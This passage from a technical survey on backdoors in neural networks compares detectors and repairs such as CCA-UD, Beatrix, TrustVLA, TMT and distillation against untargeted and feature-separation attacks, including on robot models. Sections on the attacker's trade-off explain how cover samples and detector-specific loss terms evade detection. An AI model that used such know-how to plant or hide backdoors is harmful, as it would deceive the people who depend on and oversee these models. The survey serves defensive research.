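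$$D_c(x) = \sqrt{(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(\varphi(x)-\mu_c)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to shifts in directions where clean images of a class barely vary. *LFPD* (Guo, Demontis and colleagues, 2024) uses it to pick out poisoned training images.

The toy classifier has three weight vectors that point 120 degrees apart. Suppose the clean images of each class average 4 units along that class's weight vector and vary around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. $D_c$ is then the ordinary distance from the class average, and the share of clean images farther than $r$ from their own average is $e^{-r^2/2}$. A defender who accepts false alarms on 1% of clean images sets the threshold at $r = \sqrt{2\ln 100}$, or about 3.03.

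The table compares each image with the average of the class the network predicts. Every triggered image had the features (4, 0) before the trigger changed them.

| Features | Distance moved | Answer | Distance from that class's average | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1), clean | 0 | Class 1 | 1.4 | No |
| (10, 0) | 6.0 | Class 1 | 6.0 | Yes |
| (−2, 0) | 6.0 | Class 2 or 3, tied | 3.5 | Yes |
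| (−6, 5.8) | 11.5 | Class 2 | 4.6 | Yes |
| (−1, 2.9) | 5.8 | Class 2 | 1.2 | No |

The detector flags (10, 0) even though the network still classifies it correctly. It misses (−1, 2.9), which the trigger moved almost as far, because its features resemble those of an ordinary class 2 image. The separation loss measures distance from the image's own clean features, but the detector measures distance from the normal features of the predicted class, so a trigger can move an image's features far without the detector flagging it.

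Real features often don't follow a bell curve. In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that about 60% of the features they tested did not. It is therefore safer to score some held-out clean images and set the threshold above 99% of their scores.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be too high. If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, the defender gets about 100 false alarms for every real one. A detector on a robot also checks camera images many times during a task. With 50 independent checks at a 1% false-alarm rate, about 40% of clean runs would set off an alarm.

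### Searching the training data

Looking for clusters of unusual features in the training data could expose a data-only attack such as random labelling. It doesn't help against feature separation, because the attacker doesn't share the triggered images.

An early method, Activation Clustering, splits the features of each class into two groups and treats one as poisoned if it is much smaller than the other. It works poorly if the poisoned share is tiny, and it picks the wrong group if most of the class is poisoned. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) proposes a more flexible method, CCA-UD, which compresses the features of each class to two dimensions and looks for dense regions. An image is a core point if at least 20 images, including itself, lie within a distance of 0.8 of it, and neighbouring core points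 join into one cluster. The number of clusters therefore depends on the data, and a small poisoned group can form its own cluster.

Clean classes can also split into several clusters, so CCA-UD tests whether each cluster's features change the network's predictions. It subtracts the average features of trusted images in the class from the cluster's average, then adds the difference to the features of trusted images from other classes. If the cluster is poisoned, this difference should contain the trigger's features and cause the network to assign most of those images to the cluster's class.

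With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, CCA-UD found all the poisoned clothing images, 96.5% of poisoned road signs, and 96.6% to 98.3% of poisoned digits, depending on the attack. False alarms in the poisoned classes stayed between 5.0% and 5.8%.

All those attacks had a target class, and CCA-UD's final test depends on having one, because it counts only misclassifications into the cluster's own class. Random relabelling would spread the poisoned images over all the classes. They might still form dense clusters, but adding the trigger's features to clean images would cause errors scattered across the classes, so CCA-UD would probably label the clusters clean. Counting every error might solve this, but Guo, Tondi and Barni did not try it.

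### Checking inputs to a classifier

A defender who has the model and a few trusted images can check each input as it arrives. Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020) combine two tests in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*. The first takes three measures of the size of the input's feature vector and flags the input if they are unusual for every class. The second trains new output layers on the features of trusted images and flags the input if the old and new layers classify it differently.

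On an all-to-all backdoor that makes a model classify each handwritten digit as the next one, the size test missed every triggered image. The combined method caught 89.6% of them, all by comparing the output layers, and falsely flagged 3.1% of clean images. That result makes sense if the old layers had learned to add one to the digit when the trigger is present, since clean images don't teach the new layers to do this.

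Feature separation could reverse these results. The attacker trains the later layers only on clean images, much as the defender trains the new ones, so the new layers may make the same mistake. The size test might do better, because an attacker can separate triggered features from clean ones by making them larger. It would still miss an attack that changes only the features' direction, as one based on cosine similarity could.

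#### Beatrix

The method that Ma and colleagues call Beatrix looks at how parts of the network respond together. A convolutional layer has many channels, each of which records how strongly one pattern appears at each position in the image. Beatrix multiplies the responses of every pair of channels, position by position, and adds up the products. With $v$ for the table of responses, one row per channel, the result is the Gram matrix

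$$G = vv^{\top}$$

Suppose one channel's responses at two positions are (2, 0) and another's are (0, 2). Their inner product is 0. If both channels' responses are (2, 0), the inner product is 4, although each channel's total response is still 2. A trigger that makes two channels respond in the same place therefore changes the matrix even if it doesn't change their averages. Beatrix also raises the responses to higher powers, which gives strong responses more weight.

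For each entry, the detector calculates the median and the median absolute deviation over clean images of the predicted class. It treats values within ten deviations of the median as normal and scores any value outside that range. If the median is 10 and the deviation is 0.2, the normal range is 8 to 12, and a value of 15 scores (15 − 12)/12, or 0.25. The input's score is the average over all entries, and the defender sets the threshold using clean images.

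Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on backdoors whose trigger differs from image to image. With 30 trusted images per class, Beatrix caught 99.0% of triggered CIFAR-10 photographs and 99.8% of triggered road signs. STRIP caught 20.9% and 23.0%, respectively. The reported precision implies that Beatrix's false-alarm rates were about 5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on road signs. An image-specific trigger like the one in CUBA may therefore not be enough to avoid detection. But all the backdoors they tested had a target class, and they did not test Beatrix on CUBA.

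One test applied the part of Beatrix that examines whole classes to an all-to-all backdoor. This part scores each class on whether the inputs assigned to it form two different groups, then looks for classes whose scores stand out from the rest. In an all-to-all attack, every class contains triggered images, so none stood out. Most of the raw scores were still much higher than those of unaffected classes in a model whose backdoor has one target class. A defender could use this difference only if they knew what a normal score was, for example from clean models. Because the test covered whole classes, it doesn't show how many individual triggered images Beatrix would catch.

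Beatrix may also work poorly on very long feature vectors. When Guo, Tondi and Barni ran it on a clothing classifier with 9,216 features, it separated poisoned from clean training images only slightly better than chance.

#### Following an input through the layers

Another approach, Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED), checks whether an input resembles its predicted class all the way through the network. At each layer, TED ranks how close the input is to samples of that class (*TED-LaST*, 2025). A clean image of a cat might have the ranks 3, 1, 1 and 1 over four layers, because other cats are among its nearest neighbours throughout. An image of a truck that contains the trigger and is classified as a cat might have 60, 45, 20 and 1. TED learns the usual sequences of ranks from clean inputs and flags outliers.

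TED compares each input with whatever class the network predicts, so it doesn't need a single target class. A feature-separation attack that changes the features only in late layers should leave a visible jump from one class to another. But ranks ignore distance, so the rank of (10, 0) in the toy example looks normal because its nearest clean images all belong to class 1. *TED++* (2025) adds a check at each layer for inputs that leave the neighbourhood of the clean features, which should help detect such points. However, it assumes that the attacker only poisons the training data and doesn't train the model with a separation loss.

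### Entropy in object detectors

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) adapts STRIP to networks that find several objects in one picture. Its method, Detector Cleanse, blends the contents of each predicted box with 100 pieces of clean images and averages the entropy of the class predictions. It flags the picture if any box's average entropy falls outside a normal range, which was 0.21 to 0.81 in one setting.

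The upper limit on entropy, which STRIP lacks, matters for untargeted attacks. A trigger that forces a class keeps the entropy low, but a trigger that makes an object disappear weakens the correct class without strengthening another, so the probabilities become more even and the entropy rises.

Chan and colleagues tested the detector on 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures for each of four attacks. Its accuracy ranged from 82.6% to 91.0%. For the disappearance attack, they report 87.3% accuracy, 7.7% misses and 5.0% false alarms. These figures add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all 1,000 pictures. If so, the detector missed 15.4% of the triggered pictures and raised false alarms on 10.0% of the clean ones.

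The disappearance attack is close to an untargeted one because the attacker chose no wrong class, but the attacker did choose which class would disappear (people). The untargeted detector attack by Luo and colleagues removes objects of any class. Detector Cleanse might catch this attack if a weak box remained around the missing object, but if no box remained, it would have nothing to test there.

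### Detectors tested on BadVLA

The best evidence about untargeted attacks comes from robot models. Two detectors published in 2026 monitor these models while they run, and the tests of both included BadVLA.

TrustVLA, by Fu, Guo and colleagues, uses the uncertainty scores that showed triggered scenes becoming almost uniform in the late layers. It combines this loss of variation with two other signs: how evidence builds up between layers, and unusually large differences between image patches in the earliest layer. The detector standardises the three measurements using clean runs, adds them and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The defender needs access to the model's internal states and a few clean runs, but no triggered examples.

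On OpenVLA, TrustVLA detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered BadVLA runs (99.5%) and raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs. All 11 misses came from the task suite that varies the goal. TrustVLA looks for a visible trigger in a small part of the image, so these figures may not apply to a trigger that changes the whole image.

*TMT* (2026) presents a detector with two parts. One learns what the tokens entering the model's main network normally look like. During training, it receives a mixture of clean tokens $X$ and random noise $\epsilon$ and learns to predict $\epsilon - X$. If the input contains no noise, the best prediction is $-X$, because the noise averages zero. The anomaly score at run time is therefore

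$$s(X) = \frac{\lVert X + f(X)\rVert^2}{Nd}$$

where $f(X)$ is the prediction, $N$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is their length. (The prediction also takes the previous step of the task into account.) The score stays near zero if the tokens follow the clean pattern. The other part predicts how the tokens change from one layer to the next, and a large error counts as suspicious.

*TMT* also compares its detector with ten others. Each detector learned from clean runs of three long tasks and was then tested on seven different ones. The table shows the share of triggered runs detected, then the share of clean runs falsely flagged. GoBA makes the robot pursue the attacker's goal, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper.

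| Detector | What it measures | BadVLA, untargeted | GoBA, targeted | DropVLA, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | Token patterns and changes between layers | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | Uncertainty across the scene | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| STRIP, adapted | Changes in output under disturbance | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |
| Deep SVDD | Distance from a clean centre | 0% / 43.7% | 42.9% / 42.9% | 20.0% / 16.8% |
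| DUP-MS | Mahalanobis distance and changes between layers | 0% / 0.3% | 4.9% / 0% | 1.6% / 2.0% |

TMT and TrustVLA both caught every BadVLA run at the first step after the trigger appeared, and both detected BadVLA more easily than either targeted attack. Under GoBA, a targeted attack, the robot moves sensibly towards the wrong goal, so much of the model's internal activity may look normal, whereas BadVLA disrupts the internal representation itself. Having no target helps a backdoor avoid detectors built for classifiers, but may therefore make it easier to detect in a robot.

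The comparison has some limits. *TMT* describes it as post hoc, so earlier results may have influenced its design. The part of TMT that monitors changes between layers also has its layer chosen after the other part has detected a backdoor in action. TrustVLA's result is more convincing because two research groups obtained it.

#### Why the distance tests failed

BadVLA moves triggered features far from their clean counterparts, yet the two distance-based detectors in the table caught none of the triggered runs. Badly set thresholds alone don't explain this, because both detectors almost always scored triggered runs as more normal than clean ones. In a random pair of one triggered and one clean run, Deep SVDD gave the triggered run the higher anomaly score about 3% of the time and DUP-MS about 0.1%, whereas random scoring would do so half the time.

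*TMT* doesn't explain the reversal. The trigger may replace the varied details of each scene with one common signal. Triggered features could then lie far from their clean counterparts but close to the overall average, while features from clean scenes in unfamiliar tasks lie farther from that average. This would fit the uniform pattern that TrustVLA detects, but nobody has tested the explanation.

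Some detectors did better on tasks they had seen in training. When Deep SVDD was trained on clean runs of every task, it detected 33.4% of triggered BadVLA runs, and its false-alarm rate fell from 43.7% to 3.6%. DUP-MS still detected none of them. A detector that flagged unusually low scores as well as high ones, as Detector Cleanse does with entropy, might have caught the attack.

### Searching for a backdoor with only the model

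The feature trace appears only when the network processes a triggered input. BadVLA's reference term keeps the features of clean images close to their original positions, so running clean images through the model reveals little. A defender who has only the model must therefore find the trigger, or something that acts like it, before they can see the trace.

*UMD* (2023) detects backdoors that send several true classes to different wrong ones. It reconstructs triggers for pairs of classes and looks for a group of pairs that respond to the same trigger. Averaged over several kinds of mapping, UMD was at least 17% more accurate than the best of five other detectors on CIFAR-10, 4% on road signs and 8% on a set of larger photographs.

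UMD is a sensible choice if the errors of an untargeted backdoor fall into a different wrong class for each true class. If the errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, no such pairs of true and wrong classes exist, and UMD would fail for the same reason as the pairwise version of Neural Cleanse.

Image encoders have no classes to search through. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) proposes DECREE, which needs neither labels nor a finished classifier. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes DECREE as a search for a minimal trigger in feature space, meaning a small pattern that makes the features of different images alike. DECREE looks for such a pattern because an attack such as BadEncoder pulls the features of all images containing the trigger towards those of one example.

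Feng, Tao and colleagues report that DECREE had consistently high accuracy on more than 400 backdoored encoders, across three kinds of attack. These attacks all tie the trigger to a target, so the results don't show that DECREE would find an untargeted backdoor. It might still find the trigger if feature separation moves the features of every triggered image in much the same direction. The cosine-based attack on encoders is a harder case, because one of its loss terms pushes the features of different triggered images apart.

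A defender could instead search for a small pattern that moves features as far as possible from their clean positions. But Ye and colleagues found that clean networks are also vulnerable to such patterns, so the defender would have to decide whether the pattern was suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse compares results across classes, but this search produces only one result per model, so the defender would need clean models of the same kind for comparison.

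### What each detector was tested on

The table lists the attack closest to an untargeted backdoor in each detector's tests.

| Detector | What the defender needs | Closest attack tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA-UD | Training data and the model | One target class | Found 96.5% to 100% of poisoned samples |
| Size test with new output layers | Inputs and the model | All-to-all | Caught 89.6% |
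| Beatrix | Inputs and the model | All-to-all | Raised scores for most classes, no rate for single images |
| Detector Cleanse | Inputs and predictions | Disappearance of one chosen class | Caught about 85% |
| TrustVLA | Inputs and internal states | BadVLA, truly untargeted | Caught 99.5% |
| TMT | Inputs and internal states | BadVLA, truly untargeted | Caught 100% |
| UMD | Model | All-to-all and other fixed mappings | More accurate than five rivals |
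| DECREE | Encoder | Attacks with a target | High accuracy |

Results on an all-to-all backdoor are only partial evidence, because its errors are still predictable. The robot results are direct evidence about feature separation, but the robots have no list of classes, so their errors can't be spread across classes. None of these experiments tested a classifier that had both a feature-separation backdoor and widely spread errors.

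### The attacker's trade-off

An attacker can make triggered features harder to detect by moving them a shorter distance. This may weaken the attack only slightly, since the attack on the SiamFC tracker did most of its damage well before the features reached their greatest distance.

Attackers who control only the data can reduce the separation too. Guo, Demontis and colleagues tested three attacks that include cover samples, which are training images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. The network learns from these that the trigger alone does not determine the label, so poisoned and clean features stay closer together. Beatrix and CCA-UD found at most 0.4% of the poisoned images, even at each detector's best threshold, which a defender could not have identified without knowing which images were poisoned.

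The concealment made the attacks less reliable, with success rates of 66.1% to 86.4%. The concealment also failed against LFPD, which retrains the network with an extra term that pulls together the features of images sharing distinctive local patterns. This separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. LFPD detected every poisoned image and wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of clean images. These attacks all had a target class. LFPD also needs the training data.

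An attacker who controls the loss can optimise against a particular detector. Chen, Yin and colleagues add a term that makes triggered features unstable under added image noise, because some run-time filters detect unusual stability. Their attack is targeted, but a feature-separation attacker could add a similar term, or one that penalises distance from normal features.

An untargeted attack on a classifier can become easier for one detector to catch when it avoids another. If the trigger moves images' features far from every class, an outlier test may detect them. Moving them all into the normal region of one wrong class avoids the outlier test, as (−1, 2.9) did in the toy example, but creates the kind of shortcut that Neural Cleanse is designed to detect. To avoid both, the attacker would have to send different images to the normal regions of different wrong classes. A loss that rewards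 only distance doesn't train the network to do this, and TED might still detect an image that resembled one class in the early layers and another at the end.

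## Can the backdoor be removed from a suspect model?

A defender who suspects a model but can't find the trigger can still try to repair the model or alter its inputs to disrupt any trigger. Most untargeted backdoors have at least partly survived these defenses. However, the attacks' designers ran nearly all of the tests, and some of the repairs they tried were weak.

### How the repairs work

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on a small set of trusted clean data. This keeps the clean sum in the ordinary backdoor objective and drops the poisoned one, so the defender relies on the weight changes to remove the network's response to the trigger. But a well-made backdoored model already has a low loss on clean data, so fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly. A higher learning rate changes them more but can damage ordinary performance.

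Pruning deletes neurons, or whole channels in a convolutional network. The defender runs clean images through the network and removes the channels that respond least. This should work if the backdoor has its own channels, like the trigger neurons that Gu and colleagues found in a sign classifier, but it damages the network if those channels also process ordinary images. A common version, fine-pruning, then fine-tunes the network to repair the damage.

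Distillation trains the suspect model to imitate a cleaner one, the teacher. The teacher can be a copy of the suspect model that the defender has already fine-tuned. Neural attention distillation, the version in these tests, minimises

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)+\lambda\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert A_\ell(x)-A_\ell^{\text{teacher}}(x)\big\rVert_2$$

where $A_\ell(x)$ is a map of how strongly layer $\ell$ responds to each part of the image. The images are all clean, so the suspect model never learns how the teacher would respond to a trigger.

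Mode connectivity repair needs two trained models. The defender uses clean data to find a curved path between their weights along which performance stays high, then keeps the model at the midpoint. The defender hopes this model keeps the skills the two original models share and loses the backdoor.

Input processing compresses each image, adds noise or alters its colours, without changing the model. Fewer image changes work for trackers and robots, because flipping or shifting a frame would also move the object the model has to locate.

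### Results side by side

A successful repair makes the model perform as well with the trigger as without it, and reduces its ordinary performance only slightly. The table shows performance with and without the trigger, before and after each repair. Performance means precision for the tracker, the share of correct answers for classifiers, and the share of completed tasks for the robot. With the trigger, the classifiers' figures are 100% minus the attack success rate, and the robot's are inferred from *BadVLA*'s composite scores.

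| Attack | Repair | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiamFC++ tracker | Pruning 5% of channels | 84.0 → 51.0 | 25.5 → 26.7 |
| SiamFC++ tracker | Mode connectivity | 84.0 → 84.1 | 25.5 → 22.1 |
| Random-label watermark | Mode connectivity | 90.6 → 88.2 | 7.7 → 3.8 |
| Random-label watermark | Distillation | 90.6 → 68.0 | 7.7 → 0.6 |
| Correct-label watermark | Mode connectivity | 87.0 → 86.2 | 10.2 → 20.9 |
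| Correct-label watermark | Distillation | 87.0 → 77.1 | 10.2 → 64.0 |
| CUBA | Pruning half the channels | 93.5 → 76.7 | 0.2 → 36.0 |
| CUBA | Distillation, 2 epochs | 93.5 → 93.6 | 0.2 → 18.6 |
| CUBA | Distillation, 10 epochs | 93.5 → 77.3 | 0.2 → 33.1 |
| BadVLA | Heavy JPEG compression | 95.8 → 95.2 | about 0 → about 0 |
| BadVLA | Strongest noise tested | 95.8 → 91.3 | about 0 → about 0 |

None of these repairs closed the gap without greatly reducing ordinary performance. Distillation of the correct-label watermark came closest, but it lowered the model's clean accuracy by ten points.

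Fine-tuning also left a large gap in precision between clean and triggered videos. In their tracking paper, Li and colleagues fine-tuned SiamFC++ for 20 epochs on clean data equal to 5% or 10% of a dataset, taken from either the original training sets or a new one. The gap was 58 points before fine-tuning and still more than 40 afterwards. In the watermark experiments, they report that both versions still succeeded more than 55% of the time after 100 epochs.

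*BadVLA* describes a harder test on robot models. Each model had a backdoor planted during training on one suite of tasks and could not do the other three suites. After retraining on the new suites, the models completed 70% to 100% of the clean tasks. The average composite attack score was between 90.6% and 97.9%, depending on the original suite.

Those averages include the original suite, whose score didn't change. Without it, they range from 87.5% to 97.7%. The lowest single score, 71.2%, is due to a loss of clean performance (70.0% of tasks, compared with 98.3% for the unmodified model), not a weaker trigger. The same is true of the small drops in the composite score after compression and noise.

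*Inject Once Survive Later* reports much lower success rates for BadVLA after fine-tuning, but it also presents a rival attack designed to survive fine-tuning, so its researchers had a reason to look for settings where BadVLA would fail. Whether the backdoor survives may depend on how long users train the model and which parts they update.

Changing the colours or adding noise did little to protect the tracker. Precision on triggered videos stayed below 40% even with the largest changes in hue, contrast, brightness or saturation, and below 30% with added noise. This isn't surprising, because the trigger is a visible black-and-white square, which survives most changes that leave the rest of the picture usable. Input processing might work better against CUBA's faint patterns, but Wu and Zhang didn't test it.

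### Is this resistance or weak treatment?

Wu and Zhang note that pruning and distillation lower both CUBA's attack success rate and the model's clean accuracy. Pruning half the channels in the last convolutional layer cuts the attack success rate to 64.05% and clean accuracy to 76.68%, while ten epochs of distillation cut them to 66.89% and 77.34%. They conclude that the backdoor and normal classification share neurons, so a defender can't remove the backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance.

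A defender could argue that distillation might have removed more of the backdoor with better settings. After two epochs, the attack success rate had fallen to 81.39% with no loss of clean accuracy, but in later epochs clean accuracy fell from 93.61% to 77.34%. Training on clean data shouldn't normally make a classifier that much worse at clean images, so the learning rate may have been too high or the dataset too small. Still, the model was far from repaired after two epochs, since it failed on about four in five triggered images.

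The pruning results are also hard to interpret. With 90% of the channels pruned, the model misclassified 74.7% of clean images, but the attack success rate was only 17.48%. If every wrong answer counted as a success, the trigger would have made the model far more accurate. Wu and Zhang may have tested the narrow-range version, in which only a few wrong classes count, but they don't say. If they tested that version, the triggered accuracies for CUBA in the table are too high.

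Counting every error as an attack success can overstate how well the backdoor survives in the watermark experiments. Li and colleagues pruned up to 98% of the channels and took success rates above 50% as a sign of resistance, but clean accuracy was already low at the highest pruning rates, and random guessing alone would give a 90% success rate. The distillation result for random labels is better evidence. The repaired model classified only 0.6% of triggered images correctly, well below the 10% expected from guessing, so the trigger still had a strong effect.

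The watermark fine-tuning test was also weak because Li and colleagues froze the convolutional layers and retrained only what came after them, which in ResNet-18 is just the output layer. The feature extractor therefore responded to the trigger exactly as before. BadVLA's second stage deliberately does much the same thing. A defender should retrain the feature extractor too. The tracker test updated some of the feature extractor's layers, so its result is more convincing.

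The tests of other repairs on the tracker were less fair. Pruning just 5% of the channels lowered clean precision by 33 points, and Li and colleagues don't describe any fine-tuning afterwards to recover it. For mode connectivity repair, they used a second tracker that also had a backdoor, so the two models may have shared the backdoor.

Most of these tests also used small networks and defences that were several years old. *BadVLA* used a larger model, OpenVLA, which has about seven billion parameters, but didn't test pruning or distillation. The results show that these backdoors can survive a routine clean-up, which is all that many users would do, but leave open how well they would survive if a defender tuned the repair.

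### Better results on all-to-all backdoors

Mu and colleagues had the opposite incentive, because they were presenting a defence. They tested several repairs on CIFAR-10 classifiers with all-to-all backdoors, using five types of trigger and trusted data equal to 5% of the training set.

| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% to 94.9% | 84.3% to 94.4% |
| Fine-pruning | 88.0% to 89.6% | 66.1% to 92.5% |
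| Fine-tuning | 85.5% to 93.4% | 2.8% to 7.8% |
| Neural attention distillation | 89.6% to 93.7% | 1.0% to 3.1% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 92.0% to 93.6% | 0.7% to 1.2% |
| Progressive backdoor erasing | 93.3% to 93.8% | 0.6% to 1.0% |

Adversarial neuron pruning perturbs the network's weights to find the neurons to remove, so it doesn't rely on those neurons having low activation. In progressive backdoor erasing, which Mu and colleagues proposed, the defender computes a small change to each trusted image that makes the model misclassify it, without targeting a particular wrong class. The defender then trains the model on the altered images with their correct labels, and afterward on the unaltered images to restore accuracy.

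This works if the altered images resemble triggered ones inside the network, because the model then in effect learns the correct answers for triggered images. Mu and colleagues found such a resemblance, but Abad and colleagues ran a similar test and found no preference for the backdoor's target class. The method needs neither the trigger nor a target class, so it would be a sensible candidate for removing untargeted backdoors.

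The repair can also work without trusted data if the defender has the poisoned training set. The defender starts with a random sample of that set, repairs the model, and compares the logits of the repaired and original models on every training image. The images whose logits changed least are probably clean, so the defender uses them for the next round of repair. This version reduced attack success to between 0.7% and 1.1%.

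The success rates in the table include only triggered images that land in the intended next class. If a repair left errors spread evenly over all nine wrong classes, a rate of 1% would mean about 9% errors in total, close to normal for these classifiers, but a rate of 7.8% would mean about 70%. The figures for fine-tuning could therefore leave out many remaining errors, all of which would be successes for an untargeted attacker.

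Results also vary between research groups. After fine-pruning, the attack success rate was at least 66% here but only 5.8% in the ten-target experiment by Wang, Tian and colleagues, which used the same dataset. A single result is therefore weak evidence of how well fine-pruning works.

Some newer repairs are hard to apply when the trigger is unknown. The subtraction method of Ahlers and colleagues needs triggered images, and Iwahana and colleagues reconstruct the trigger's displacement only for backdoors with a target class. Neither result shows how well either repair would work on a classifier with a feature-separation backdoor.

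### Disabling the trigger may not remove the backdoor

Even when a repair stops the known trigger from working, other patterns may produce the same effect. Abad and colleagues tested this in 2026 on image classifiers with four kinds of targeted backdoor. They searched for what they call alternative triggers, small changes to each image that raised the probability of the target class and moved the features in the same direction as the original trigger.

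On CIFAR-10, neural attention distillation cut the original trigger's success rate to 8–10%, about chance level, but the alternative triggers still succeeded 63–85% of the time. After BAN, a 2024 defence that fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons, the original triggers succeeded 9–21% of the time and the alternatives 74–87%.

In the toy road-sign classifier, a repair could teach the feature extractor to ignore the sticker without changing the output layer. Any other pattern that moved the features to (0.5, 3) would still produce "speed limit".

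Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the alternative triggers with correct labels, then searched again. For three of the four backdoors in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the new search succeeded at least 95% of the time. For the fourth, whose trigger differs from image to image, it succeeded only 10% of the time at the same limit on pixel changes.

These results probably overstate how much of the backdoor remains. A classifier with no backdoor also has a region of feature space for speed-limit signs, and an ordinary targeted adversarial attack can often move a stop sign's features into it. Abad and colleagues don't report the same search on an unpoisoned network, so we can't tell how many of the successes depend on the backdoor. The changes follow the trigger's direction, but this doesn't show that they depend on the backdoor, because the search favors changes that follow that direction.

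Their experiments also don't cover untargeted backdoors. A feature-separation backdoor could have a similar weakness, because training a tracker to ignore one printed square wouldn't train its later layers to handle the displaced features. Another pattern that displaced the features in the same way might still make the tracker fail. A defender should therefore test a repaired model on more than the known trigger and compare the results with those of a clean model.

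### Prevention

In their tracking and watermark papers, Li and colleagues recommend using trusted training resources. That means trusted data, a trusted party to run the training and a trusted source for any downloaded weights, each of which protects against a different attack.

Users can prevent feature-separation attacks by training the network from scratch on their own machines with a standard loss. This doesn't protect against poisoned data, such as randomly relabelled images. Vetting the data helps but is rarely practical for web-scale datasets.

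A user who starts from someone else's weights loses much of this protection. *BadVLA* shows that a backdoor can survive when a user retrains a downloaded robot model on clean data for new tasks. A digital signature can confirm that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the publisher's model was clean. An honest publisher may have used poisoned data or an untrustworthy contractor without knowing it.

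The surest remedy for a suspect model is to discard its weights and train a new model from scratch on trusted data. This removes everything the attacker did to the weights, but many users lack the resources to do it. The new model may still be vulnerable to universal adversarial perturbations.
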